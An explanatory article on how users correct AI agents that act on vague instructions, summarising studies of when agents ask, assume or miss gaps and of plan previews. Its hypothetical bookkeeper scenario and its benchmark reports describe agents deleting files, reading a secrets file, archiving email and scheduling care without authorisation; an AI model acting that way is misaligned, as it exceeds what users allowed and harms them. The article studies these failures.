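# Correcting an AI agent after a vague instruction

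## What it takes to correct an agent that acts for you

An AI agent is a system that can act as well as answer, for example by editing files, browsing the web or sending messages. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, connected to tools such as a browser, an email account or a program that runs code. Delegating to an agent means giving it a task and the authority to decide how to do it. People usually delegate in a sentence or two, and the agent decides the rest. When the result is not what they wanted, they have to find out what the agent did, work out which of its choices was wrong, explain the mistake in a way the agent can use, and repair any damage.

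A vague instruction to a chatbot is a smaller problem, because a bad answer does nothing until somebody acts on it. An agent can edit files, spend money and contact outside services after one instruction, before the user sees any result (*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, 2026). According to *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of the gap between what companies promise of agents and what users experience, users who delegate must also set limits on the agent, check its progress, step in at the right moment and recover from its failures.

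Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm tells an agent to "clear out the old invoices". "Old" could mean dated before the current tax year, already paid, or past the period for which the law requires the firm to keep them. "Clear out" could mean delete or archive. The job could cover only the bookkeeper's own folder or the shared drive as well. Together, these give twelve possible readings. The bookkeeper meant "archive the paid invoices in my folder", but the agent deletes every invoice dated before the current tax year, including those on the shared drive, and then truthfully reports that it has cleared out the old invoices.

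A request like this one is an underspecified, or vague, instruction because it leaves open a choice that affects the result. When an agent fills such a gap without telling the user, it makes a silent assumption, as the bookkeeper's agent did three times.

### Why the instruction is never complete

Better instructions help, and the word "archive" would have saved the bookkeeper's files, but no instruction covers every case. Economists and lawyers know this problem from contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible situation, and nobody can list them all. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, 2018) applies this point to AI. Contracts between people are usually incomplete, perhaps necessarily so, but they still work because law and culture fill in the unwritten terms. A new clerk who gets the bookkeeper's request already knows that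 tax inspectors exist and that colleagues may need their own files. The paper is about the objectives designers give AI systems, not a user's one-line request, so the parallel is loose, but both are incomplete for the same reason. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about language models, because real applications have too many possible outcomes for anyone to specify the right action in each.

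People also have good reasons not to try to give a perfect instruction. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) takes up a principle that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs proposed in 1986, that people in conversation try to minimise their joint effort from the moment one of them starts to speak until both accept that the point has been understood. On this principle, a short, imperfect utterance that the listener helps to repair often takes less joint effort than a perfect one. Users seem to bring this habit to agents. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) describes them as compressing what they intend into a brief prompt.

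Stating every requirement up front also causes problems. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, put only some of them in each prompt, and checked how well the outputs met the stated and unstated ones. The models often guessed the unstated requirements, but not consistently. Putting every requirement into a single prompt made performance worse because the models had trouble following long, complex instructions. Newer models may handle long prompts better, but the bookkeeper would still have to think of every requirement in advance.

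Delegating a task hands over discretion as well as work. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) call this unavoidable in *Babysitting AI Agents*, because the agent interprets the request, plans, picks its actions and decides how to report them. Its control over reporting especially matters for correction, since the user wants to check the agent's choices and the agent writes the account of them. Users can keep some discretion by being more specific. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) distinguish coarse-grained requests, which leave the agent to break the task down, from fine-grained ones. But a user who specifies the task finely enough to leave no discretion has done most of the planning, and gains little by having the agent move the files.

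### Two gulfs

Hardly any of this difficulty arises when the bookkeeper moves the invoices by hand. The bookkeeper opens a folder, drags an invoice to the archive and sees it go. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan (1998) explained that people find such interfaces easy because the objects stay in view, each action is small and reversible, and its effect shows at once. The bookkeeper notices a mistake at the first file rather than the four-hundredth. The bookkeeper may not need a definition of "old", and may only discover one on meeting a borderline case.

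Brennan contrasted this with typed commands, which are closer to delegation. In one example, Don copies two files into a directory named "public" for his supervisor to review. After each command, the system returns only a prompt. Don later finds that he never created the directory, so the system wrote the first file to a file called "public" and then overwrote it with the second. Both commands were legal, so the system had no error to report. Don needed evidence of how the system had carried out a command even when it succeeded, and the prompt didn't provide it.

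The standard vocabulary for this comes from Donald Norman's *Cognitive Engineering* (1986), which describes two gaps between a person and a machine. The gulf of execution is the distance between what a user wants and what they can express to the system. The user crosses it by forming an intention, specifying a sequence of actions and executing them. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between what the system has done and what the user can make out of it. To cross it, the user has to perceive the system's state, interpret it and compare it with the goal. Together with the goal itself, these steps make seven stages, which Norman offered as an approximation because people skip and repeat them.

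Delegating to an agent can spare a person the work of bridging the gulf of execution, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct. Norman describes someone who thinks a printed letter looks wrong and forms three intentions, each leading to the next: to improve its appearance, to change indented paragraphs to block paragraphs, and to replace one formatting code with another throughout the source file. Someone who delegates can form only the first intention and leave the others to the agent, but then they don't see what those others are. If the new letter also looks wrong, the cause could be the choice of block paragraphs or a mistake in replacing the codes, and these need different corrections. Without the second and third intentions to check the result against, the person can say little more than that the letter still looks wrong.

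Delay makes an agent's mistakes harder to correct. Norman owned a refrigerator with one dial labeled for the freezer and another for fresh food, but each dial affected both compartments. The instructions said to allow 24 hours for the temperature to settle, and by then the user no longer remembered the adjustment well enough to correct it. An agent that works for an hour before presenting a finished result leaves its user in much the same position, except that this user never saw the choices that led to the result.

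### The autopilot and the first officer

Norman (1989) argued in *The "Problem" of Automation*, a paper for the Royal Society that appeared in print in 1990, that automation does harm when it gives the people in charge too little feedback, and that the amount of automation is not itself to blame. On this view, even if the trouble starts when a machine takes over the intermediate steps, it doesn't follow that the machine should take over fewer of them.

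The argument rests on aviation cases. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and by then the crew had no time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and fell 31,500 feet before they recovered it. On another flight, an autopilot quietly corrected for a growing imbalance while fuel poured out of one wing. The crew caught the leak only because the second officer noticed an odd gauge reading and mentioned it. A third case involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after the first officer warned that the approach was too low and got no reply. The captain, who rarely replied to anything, was incapacitated and possibly dead.

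Norman then imagined a captain who hands the controls to a first officer instead of an autopilot. The flying is just as automatic to the captain. But a first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain would start to look for the cause. Designers understandably leave such remarks out of automatic devices because the devices work without them.

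This argument is persuasive but largely untested. It draws on accident reports and a thought experiment, and Norman was still planning the formal version of the experiment. Norman also did not know how to supply the missing feedback, because alarms and constant messages tended to irritate crews as much as they informed them. The problem is harder for agents than for autopilots because the bookkeeper and the agent disagree about the goal without knowing it, whereas everyone in the cockpit agrees that the plane should fly level. The agent would therefore have to show what it took "old" to mean, as well as report its progress ("340 files removed").

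A trace is the record of steps, reasoning and screenshots that an agent shows its user, and a self-report is the agent's own summary of what it did and whether it succeeded. The cockpit cases suggest that users may miss a problem even when the trace shows it. In the fuel-leak case, the autopilot turned the control wheel in plain view of the crew, but nobody noticed until the second officer had raised the alarm. When Norman took part in an informal re-run in a NASA simulator, the second officer missed the wheel again, despite having read the accident report. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proves that audit logs and causal traces alone cannot, in general, establish which actions belonged to which delegation. Even a careful reader of a log that correctly lists every deletion on the firm's shared drive might be unable to tell whether the deletions came from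 the bookkeeper's request.

### Common ground

The first officer's remark works because it keeps two people's understanding of the flight consistent. Clark and Brennan call people's mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions their common ground. Adding to it is called grounding, which has two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. In one of their recorded conversations, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says no. On this account, only then has he managed to ask his question. People need to understand each other only well enough for their current purpose.

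In conversation, the evidence that a listener has understood is often just that they carry on in a fitting way, as when someone answers a question. But when the bookkeeper tells an agent to "clear out the old invoices", the fitting response is to start clearing, which the agent can do under any of the twelve readings. Seeing it start gives the bookkeeper almost no information about which reading it chose, so a misunderstanding is easy to miss.

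*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of common ground to agents. It uses the term in a limited, practical sense to mean agreement about goals, the state of things and likely outcomes, without suggesting that an agent understands as a person does. Eight of its twelve challenges concern particular information that the user needs to give the agent or the agent needs to give the user.

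| Direction | What has to get across | In the invoices example |
|---|---|---|
| User to agent | The goal | Which invoices count as old |
| User to agent | Preferences about how to reach it | Archive, do not delete |
| User to agent | What to do differently next time | "Old" means paid, next month too |
| Agent to user | What it is able to do | It can write to the shared drive |
| Agent to user | What it is about to do | Delete 340 files |
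| Agent to user | What it is doing now | It has moved on to the shared drive |
| Agent to user | Side effects | Colleagues have lost files |
| Agent to user | Whether it achieved the goal | Which files went, and by what rule |

The other four apply to every exchange: how the user can verify the agent's behaviour, how the agent can avoid seeming inconsistent, how much detail to give, and which past interactions to take into account. Limiting detail conflicts with most of the table's other entries. Bansal and colleagues imagine a social media agent that reports every small change, so its user overlooks the one notice that matters, about a post moved to a badly chosen day. In another of their scenarios, which closely resembles the bookkeeper's, an agent that manages storage deletes files nobody has opened for a while, including critical project documents. They drew the list from earlier research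 and their own experience of building agents. Most of the examples are hypothetical, and the list doesn't measure how often these problems occur.

### Five steps

Put in the order in which a user meets them, these difficulties divide a correction into five steps.

1. Notice the unwanted result. The bookkeeper may learn of it only weeks later, when a customer rings about an unpaid bill from the previous tax year and the invoice isn't there.
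2. Find the choice that caused it. The missing invoice was unpaid, so the agent must have misread "old". Its absence from the folder does not reveal whether the agent archived or deleted it, or whether the shared drive lost files too.
3. Say what should change. "You shouldn't have removed that invoice" identifies a file, and the agent might restore that file and leave the rule alone. "By old I meant paid" identifies the choice.
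4. Have the change taken up. Bansal and colleagues describe a user who asks for code that sorts customer orders by date and filters out some customers. The filter mishandles names with special characters. The user says so, and the agent mends the filter but breaks the sorting.
5. Repair the effects. Archived invoices can go back where they were. Deleted ones perhaps cannot, and Tomašev and colleagues argue for stricter controls on irreversible actions of this kind before anyone delegates them.

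A failure at one step blocks the later ones. A user who notices nothing will not look for a cause, and a user who picks the wrong cause will ask for the wrong change, even if the request is clear. The order can vary, and a sensible bookkeeper would try to recover the deleted files before arguing about what "old" means. But even an urgent repair depends on knowing what the agent changed. If the bookkeeper never finds out about the shared drive, the restored folder will look complete, and the colleagues' invoices will stay deleted.

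## How agents fill the gaps in an instruction, and when they ask

When an agent reaches a gap in its instruction, it can ask the user, state an assumption and proceed, or proceed without recognising the gap. In the bookkeeper's case, it could ask whether "old" means paid or dated before the current tax year, and wait for the answer. It could say it takes "old" to mean dated before the current tax year, and start deleting. Or it could start deleting without noticing that "old" is ambiguous.

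If the agent asks what "old" means, the bookkeeper can settle the matter before any file is moved. If the agent states its assumption, even after finishing, the bookkeeper can see which choice was wrong and correct it by saying "no, I meant paid." If the agent simply starts deleting, the bookkeeper sees only a shorter list of files and a report that the job is done. Neither shows that "old" had a second reading, so the bookkeeper may not notice the mistake until later, if at all. The bookkeeper also can't tell whether the agent missed the ambiguity or noticed it and didn't mention it.

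### How often agents ask, assume or miss the gap

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, counted these responses in deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. To learn what people leave out, they had three junior researchers use one such agent for two weeks and rewrite any question whose answer disappointed them. In 176 of 203 pairs of first and final questions, the final version added information. The first versions most often lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or a population (45%), followed by a precise technical term (37%) and a preference about the answer (33%).

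The team then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and gave three agents both the original and the edited versions. When all of these details were removed, the agents responded as follows on ResearchQA, the benchmark that supplied the most questions.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Missed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
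| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |

The mix of responses depends on the questions. On another of the benchmarks, DR Tulu stated an assumption in 51% of its answers and missed the gap in 48%. But no agent asked more than 18.1% of the time on any benchmark. The set-up probably explains part of this, since the agents weren't told that a question might be incomplete, and an agent that asked had to return a question instead of a report. Still, agents rarely ask in real coding sessions either.

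The stripped questions produced much worse answers. A language model scored each answer on how well it met the need behind the original, complete question, and DR Tulu's average on ResearchQA fell from 0.79 to 0.29. But the citations supported the claims about as well as before. One question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsils, the answer shifted towards bleeding from the lungs, and its score halved. A surgeon would quickly notice the mismatch, but a patient's relative might miss it because the report looked careful and had good references.

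Wen and colleagues checked whether each word in an agent's searches came from the user's question, an earlier search or a document the agent had already found. When they removed details from the question, more of the words came from none of these, so the agent presumably filled in the missing details with what its training made likely.

In three of the four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that missed the gap, probably because agents notice mainly the severe gaps and guess the mild ones correctly without noticing them. The study also scored only the first answer, with no reply from a user, so it didn't measure whether stating an assumption makes the agent easier to correct. In one case, the team replaced the species name *Duddingtonia flagrans* with "a fungus". DR Tulu said it would cover "two closely related, evidence-rich systems",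 and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. The first answer was poor, but anyone who read that line would know to supply the species name.

### Which gaps do the damage

A research report can go wrong only by answering a different question, but an agent that changes files can also fail to finish, or finish by doing something it should not have done. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates these failures. It uses 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions or reporting on access logs, each written in seven versions. One version is complete. Each of the other six makes the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. For a line-counting task, the complete version asks for the exact number of lines in a file, the ambiguous-goal version asks for a suitable summary, and the missing-goal version names the file without saying what to produce.

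The experiment covered five models, each run in four harnesses. A harness is the program around a model that assembles the text it sees and carries out its actions. Three attempts at every combination gave 20,160 runs. In the table below, a run succeeds only if the agent finishes the task and keeps to all its constraints.

| Version of the instruction | Finished | Kept to constraints | Succeeded | Asked a question | Estimated success with answers |
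|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

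An unclear goal mostly stops the agent from finishing. Unclear context, such as which of several data sources to trust, has a similar effect and also makes the agent process about 66,600 more tokens (the word fragments models read and write) than it would with complete instructions. When the constraints are unclear, the agent finishes about as often as usual but breaks them along the way.

That last failure is the hardest for a user to catch. In one task the agent had to write a report from access logs. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced twelve reports across two harnesses and two versions of the instruction, and all twelve were byte-for-byte identical. In some of the runs, though, the agent had also opened a file of secrets that it should not have read, and a user could not have discovered this by checking the report.

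The zero in the bottom row should be read with caution, because Huang and colleagues judged the agents by constraints they had deliberately removed from the instruction, and gave them tempting tools whose use would break those constraints. An agent can hardly obey a rule it has no way of knowing. But a sensible employee would guess many of these rules, such as not opening credentials that the job does not require.

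The last column is an estimate, because nobody answered the agents' questions. For each run where the agent asked a question, the team replaced the outcome with the average success rate of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. Estimated success is the average of (1 − C)J + CF, where C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it did not, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the success rate with complete instructions. The estimate is generous because it assumes that one question recovers everything the instruction left out.

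On this estimate, answering agents' questions would help them finish much more than it would keep them within their constraints. The finishing rate would rise by 15.4 percentage points, averaged over ambiguous and missing goals. The share of runs that keep to unclear constraints would rise by 4.5 points, to only 30.1%, because agents seldom ask when constraints are unclear. When the goal was missing, 31.8% of runs contained a question, and answers would have rescued about three quarters of those runs, a gain of 24 points. When the constraints were missing, answers would have rescued 65% of the runs with a question, but only 4.9% of runs contained one, so the gain is 3 points.

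Agents also react differently to a missing detail and an ambiguous one. When the goal is missing, they succeed less often than when it is ambiguous, but they ask more than twice as often. If they got answers, they would succeed more often with the missing goal. An ambiguous instruction gives the agent something to act on, so it acts without asking. The bookkeeper's "old" is ambiguous in this way. If the request had been only "clear out the invoices", the agent might have been more likely to ask which ones.

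How often an agent asks questions depends heavily on its harness. When instructions were unclear, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in a harness called NullClaw and 3.0% in another called OpenClaw. Someone whose agent never asks questions may therefore get more of them by using the same model in a different product.

### Too many questions and too few

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) let agents ask a simulated user for missing details. They removed details from tasks in three benchmarks and ran agents on the altered tasks to see whether each removal mattered. They then sorted the tasks by whether agents always failed without the detail, had mixed outcomes, or reliably guessed it. The final set has 285 tasks. A language model played the user. It knew the missing details and answered questions only about them.

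Answers helped, though usually not enough to make up for the missing details. On a benchmark of tasks that require choosing among many software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 had three attempts at each task. It solved every task at least once with complete instructions, 47% with details removed, and 78% when it could ask about the missing details. Pu and colleagues also compared ways of degrading an instruction and found vague wording such as "the file" particularly misleading. It often led agents to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas omitting the detail might have prompted a question. This fits the difference between ambiguous and missing goals in AM-Bench.

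The models, all since superseded, differed widely in how often they asked questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of runs on the tool benchmark and 81% on a software repair benchmark, while Gemini 3 Flash asked in 50% and 0%. A language model reviewed the questions and judged that, in runs where the models asked anything, GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% and Gemini 3 Flash asked too little in 31%.

An agent can ask often and still ask badly. The reviewing model found faults of wording or form in 97% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked questions, compared with 45% for Gemini 3 Flash. The most common fault was packing several questions into one. GPT-5.2 also misinterpreted the reply in 30% of those runs. On the tool benchmark, each of its questions improved results less than half as much as each of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

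On the software repairs, GPT-5.2's score rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask questions, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs and stayed at 79%. Whether GPT-5.2 asked too much depends on how much of a burden its questions are to the person answering them.

The agents adjusted how much they asked when they had some information about how busy the user was. In one experiment, Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to answer, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Over 300 runs, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the executive 124. Its average score for partial progress was 64.9% with the waiting user, 56.0% with the executive, and 39.3% when it could not ask at all. Telling an agent how busy one is seems to be an easy way to control how much it asks, at least with this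 model.

### When a question is worth its cost

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, gave a general rule for this choice. A system that is unsure what its user wants should compare the expected value of acting with that of not acting. Let p be the probability that the user has a certain goal, given the evidence, and let u be the value of an outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. Then:

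- Value of acting = p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal)
- Value of not acting = p × u(do not act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(do not act, no goal)

The system should act when p, the probability that the user wants the action, is above the point where acting and not acting have equal expected value. That threshold is the harm of an unwanted action divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a wanted one. If an unwanted action does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the system should be at least 90% sure before acting. The system can also open a dialogue with the user, which has its own benefits and harms. This is typically best when p is too high to ignore but too low to act on. Horvitz tested the approach in LookOut, an email assistant that decided when to help schedule meetings.

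An agent given a task can rarely do nothing, so it usually has to guess or ask. The expected loss from guessing is the chance of a wrong guess multiplied by the average loss from a wrong guess, which depends on whether the user notices the error.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a guess has a 5% chance of being wrong. A question takes 1 minute to answer, an error the user notices takes 10 minutes to fix, and an unnoticed error eventually loses 60 minutes. If the user notices half of all errors, a wrong guess loses 35 minutes on average. Since only 5% of guesses are wrong, the average loss per guess is 1.75 minutes, so the agent should ask. If the user notices 90% of errors, a wrong guess loses 15 minutes on average and the average loss per guess is 0.75 minutes, so the agent should proceed without asking. Asking and guessing take the same time on average when the user notices 80% of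 errors.

The two cases differ only in how well the user can see what the agent did. The agent is equally good at guessing in both, and the question is equally easy. A display that makes errors easier to notice therefore reduces the number of questions worth asking, while an agent whose work is hard to check should ask more. An agent should also ask more when its action is hard to reverse. If it is about to delete the invoices for good, even an error that the bookkeeper notices may take an hour to fix, so guessing loses 3 minutes on average however watchful the bookkeeper is.

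The rule's weakness is that the agent has to estimate the 5% chance of a wrong guess itself. An agent that has not recognised the gap will in effect put that chance at zero, so it will not ask, however small the penalty for asking.

### Training agents to ask better questions

Training can in principle teach an agent to recognise gaps in an instruction and judge which are worth asking about. Choosing the questions whose answers reveal most about the user is a natural approach, but those answers may not help with the task. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers may reveal a lot about the traveller but doesn't help the agent choose, whereas asking about a deadline for arrival may settle the choice.

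Their method measures the worth of a question by trying both courses. During training, a simulated user has a hidden goal. From the same point in a conversation, the program runs several continuations in which the agent first asks a particular question, and several in which it proceeds as it otherwise would. The difference between the average scores is what the question was worth:

g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

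Here h is the conversation so far, z is what the question is about, Q is the expected score after asking, and V is the expected score from proceeding. If runs with the question averaged 0.8 and runs without it averaged 0.5, the question would be worth 0.3. The agent may still ask questions in the runs used for V, so a question's value includes only what it adds to the expected score from those runs.

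A small second model, the controller, learns from these measured differences to predict a question's value from the conversation alone. It picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it only if that value is above zero. The same runs also train the agent to choose questions and use the answers. As the agent improves, a question may become more valuable because the agent uses the answer better, or less valuable because the agent can manage without it. The controller therefore has to keep learning too. Freezing it partway through training lowered scores by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

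With a small model, Qwen3-4B, the method had the best average score in all ten test settings. It scored 63.7% on travel planning, against 50.5% for the best alternative, and correctly judged whether an instruction was incomplete in 84.0% of cases, against 77.5% for the best alternative. Two of its other leads were under a point, which is within the variation between training runs. Without the controller, the trained agent still scored 59.5% on travel planning, keeping most of its gain, so the agent itself had learned something about asking. But it cleared up every necessary point in only 35% of requests with missing information.

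CLEAT chooses what to ask about from a ready-made list. In software work, someone first has to work out what belongs on such a list. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this using bug reports, which a coding agent has to turn into working fixes. From 112 reports that experts had marked as badly incomplete, they derived six kinds of missing information. They then removed different combinations of these from other reports and ran an agent on 700 of the edited reports. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

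They used Shapley values to estimate which kinds of information mattered most. This method from game theory divides a joint result among its parts by averaging what each part contributes across the possible combinations. Information about the error itself, such as the message or the list of calls that led to the crash, ranked first, with about a third of the total weight. Details of how to make the repair, the software version and the steps to reproduce the fault followed. A description of the correct behaviour ranked fifth, ahead of external references. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is only a tendency. It makes sense, though, because an error message often points to the faulty file, while a description of the correct behaviour leaves the agent to find it.

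A question about something important is useless if the user cannot answer it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the complete report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Answerable questions tended to ask for things a person can see, copy or do, such as an error message, their Python version, a ten-line example or the output of a test. People can seldom say in which order the program's internal layers execute. As the number of questions grew, a smaller share were answerable and success levelled off.

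The team used these findings to design a reward for training CLARITI, a small model whose only job is to ask questions before the coding agent starts. The reward is the average of four scores, which measure whether the report already contains the answer, whether the questions are specific to this report, whether the user could answer them, and how much the information they seek tends to matter. A set of questions that fails an early check gets no credit for the later ones, so the model cannot gain reward by asking for facts it already has.

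| Questions from | Repairs that passed the tests | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. About the error itself, it asked 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5. On one report, GPT-5 produced only questions the user could not answer, while CLARITI asked no questions.

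The evidence that rewarding answerability helps is weaker. When the team left it out of the reward, success fell to 24.4%, and they concluded that unanswerable questions do active harm. But the share of answerable questions had dropped only from 37% to 34%, which seems too little to explain such a fall. The complete report did not answer most of CLARITI's questions either, although a real user might know more than it contains.

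This affects the ask-or-guess rule, which was based on the assumption that a question always settles the gap. Suppose, on the earlier figures, that only 37% of questions do. The agent then spends a minute on the question and still has to guess 63% of the time, so asking takes about 2.1 minutes on average, compared with 1.75 for guessing. On these figures, an agent does better to guess unless more than about 57% of its questions settle the gap.

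Both training studies used simulated users, who answered whenever the agent asked and never grew tired of questions. These gains may therefore be smaller with real people.

### Gaps about authority

The bookkeeper's request also leaves open what the agent may touch. The agent can write to the shared drive, but the bookkeeper may not have meant it to. A wrong guess about authority can do no visible damage, and a rule that counts minutes will then miss it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes the suggestions and also archives several threads and deletes some promotions. She loses nothing important, but she had not asked it to do either.

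The researchers, from Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, collected 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions and expanded them into 286 test tasks. Each task specifies the instruction, what counts as finishing, and which actions the user has not authorised. No technical barrier blocks those actions, because the aim is to see whether the agent holds back by itself. The agent can finish every task without them. A simulated user answers the agent's questions but does not otherwise watch it.

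Across four models, three harnesses and two levels of reasoning effort, agents took unauthorised actions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% between configurations. Runs that finished the task were about as likely to include an unauthorised action, at 19.1%. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, though it lowered the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 17.0% to 13.9% and raised it for Claude Sonnet 5 from 16.2% to 19.6%.

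The 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday use, because every task is based on a case in which an agent had already overstepped and includes a pressure to do so again. Vague authority, where the instruction leaves its extent or stopping point unclear, is one of 14 such pressures, and 118 of the tasks involve malicious text planted by a third party. In matched pairs of tasks, however, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than under malicious pressure (17.6%). The count also leaves out any unauthorised action that the researchers had not listed in advance.

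Judgments can also differ on where the limit lies. In one task, the user asked the AI agent to send the dates of some performances to a booking agent. The AI agent also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. A human judge thought this went beyond the request, but the language model used to score the runs did not flag it.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped their authority in 14.0% of runs, against 21.6% for the rest. Asking may not have caused this difference. In 68% of the runs that contained both a question and an unauthorised action, the agent asked its first question only after the first such action, when the user could object to it but not prevent it. The runs also differed in other ways, and Zhang and colleagues call for studies with real users before treating the link as causal.

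Users can instead state the limits in the request. In AM-Bench, agents kept to the constraints in 98.7% of runs when the instruction was complete, and the researchers advise users to state limits before anything else. Those runs lasted at most five minutes, though. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents on long tasks as advocates for patients, with a written guide on when they needed consent. Agents opened the guide in 76% of runs. They still acted without the necessary permission in 29% of those runs, compared with 39% of the runs in which they had not opened it. For example, some scheduled care that the patient had not agreed to.

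## Showing the plan or the action before it happens

An agent asks about a gap in an instruction only if it notices the gap, and agents miss most of them. A preview can reveal a misreading even when the agent has noticed nothing. If the bookkeeper's agent displays "Delete all invoices dated before the current tax year" and waits, the bookkeeper can see that it has misread "old", a word it never treated as ambiguous.

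Designers have tried several kinds of preview. A plan preview lists the steps an agent intends to take. A paraphrase restates a command or a piece of code in plain language. An action preview shows a single action in its final form, such as an email as the recipient will see it. A dry run works out the effects of a job without causing them. An approval prompt lets the user allow or refuse one action before it runs.

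### Plans the user can edit

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The user types a task, and the agent asks a question if it judges the task unclear. It then writes a plan in plain language. The user can edit the steps directly, ask for changes in a message or have the agent write a new plan. The agent starts work only when the user accepts the plan.

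Changing a plan takes much less time than redoing a run that has lasted minutes or hours. A plan can also reveal choices that the user would not have thought to mention. If someone asks for a Surface laptop charger, the agent might plan to look on Amazon. A user who knows that only Microsoft's site sells the official charger can change that step.

Users can see only the choices that a plan mentions, and Magentic-UI's plans were short, with a median of two steps on three sets of test tasks. Twelve people each tried the system for an hour, and one of their tasks was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. One participant had to correct the agent during the run because it had assumed, when looking up prices, that the family did not live in Washington State. Seven of the twelve edited plans before the run, usually to add preferences. Another participant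 said they were "generally quite lenient on the plans" because they did not yet know how the system worked.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu et al., 2024) puts the plan inside a document. A researcher highlights a question in their project notes, picks one of several plans the agent proposes, and edits it like any other list. The researcher can take over some steps and leave others to the agent. If an edit makes the later steps pointless, the system replaces them. The researcher can also run one step at a time and revise the rest of the plan after seeing each result.

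Sixteen researchers used both Cocoa and a chat window connected to the same agent to work on questions from their own projects. Their median rating for ease of steering was 4 out of 5 for Cocoa and 3 for the chat window, and nobody rated Cocoa lower. Ratings for ease of use and for the usefulness of the results did not differ significantly. The participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they ran.

Because the comparison was with ordinary chat, the study can't separate the benefit of seeing a plan in advance from the benefit of changing it midway. Participants' comments suggest that being able to change the plan mattered a good deal, since several changed direction only after seeing what an early step had produced.

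Seven of the researchers then used Cocoa for a week, and some wanted to see what information it used to write its plans. One researcher could not tell whether it drew on other plans in the same document. It did, but the display did not show this. An agent can pick up a wrong assumption from old notes, and a list of steps will not show where the assumption came from.

### Plausible plans with mistakes in them

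A user can correct a plan only after noticing what is wrong with it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people notice such flaws, using 248 participants and an agent built on GPT-3.5, a model now long superseded. Each participant worked through six simulated everyday tasks, three with correct plans and three with flawed ones.

The experiment's four groups differed in whether participants could edit the plans and whether they could check and change each action during execution. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. He and colleagues counted this trust as well placed when a participant trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one.

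In the table below, the ranges cover all four groups. The last two columns compare the two groups that could not intervene during execution.

| Task | Plan | Trust well placed | Correct outcomes, plan fixed | Correct outcomes, plan editable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 11–27% | 0% | 10% |
| Pay a credit card debt | Flawed | 11–21% | 78% | 66% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 44% | 36% |
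| Set and change alarms | Correct | 80–97% | 95% | 75% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 82–90% | 98% | 92% |
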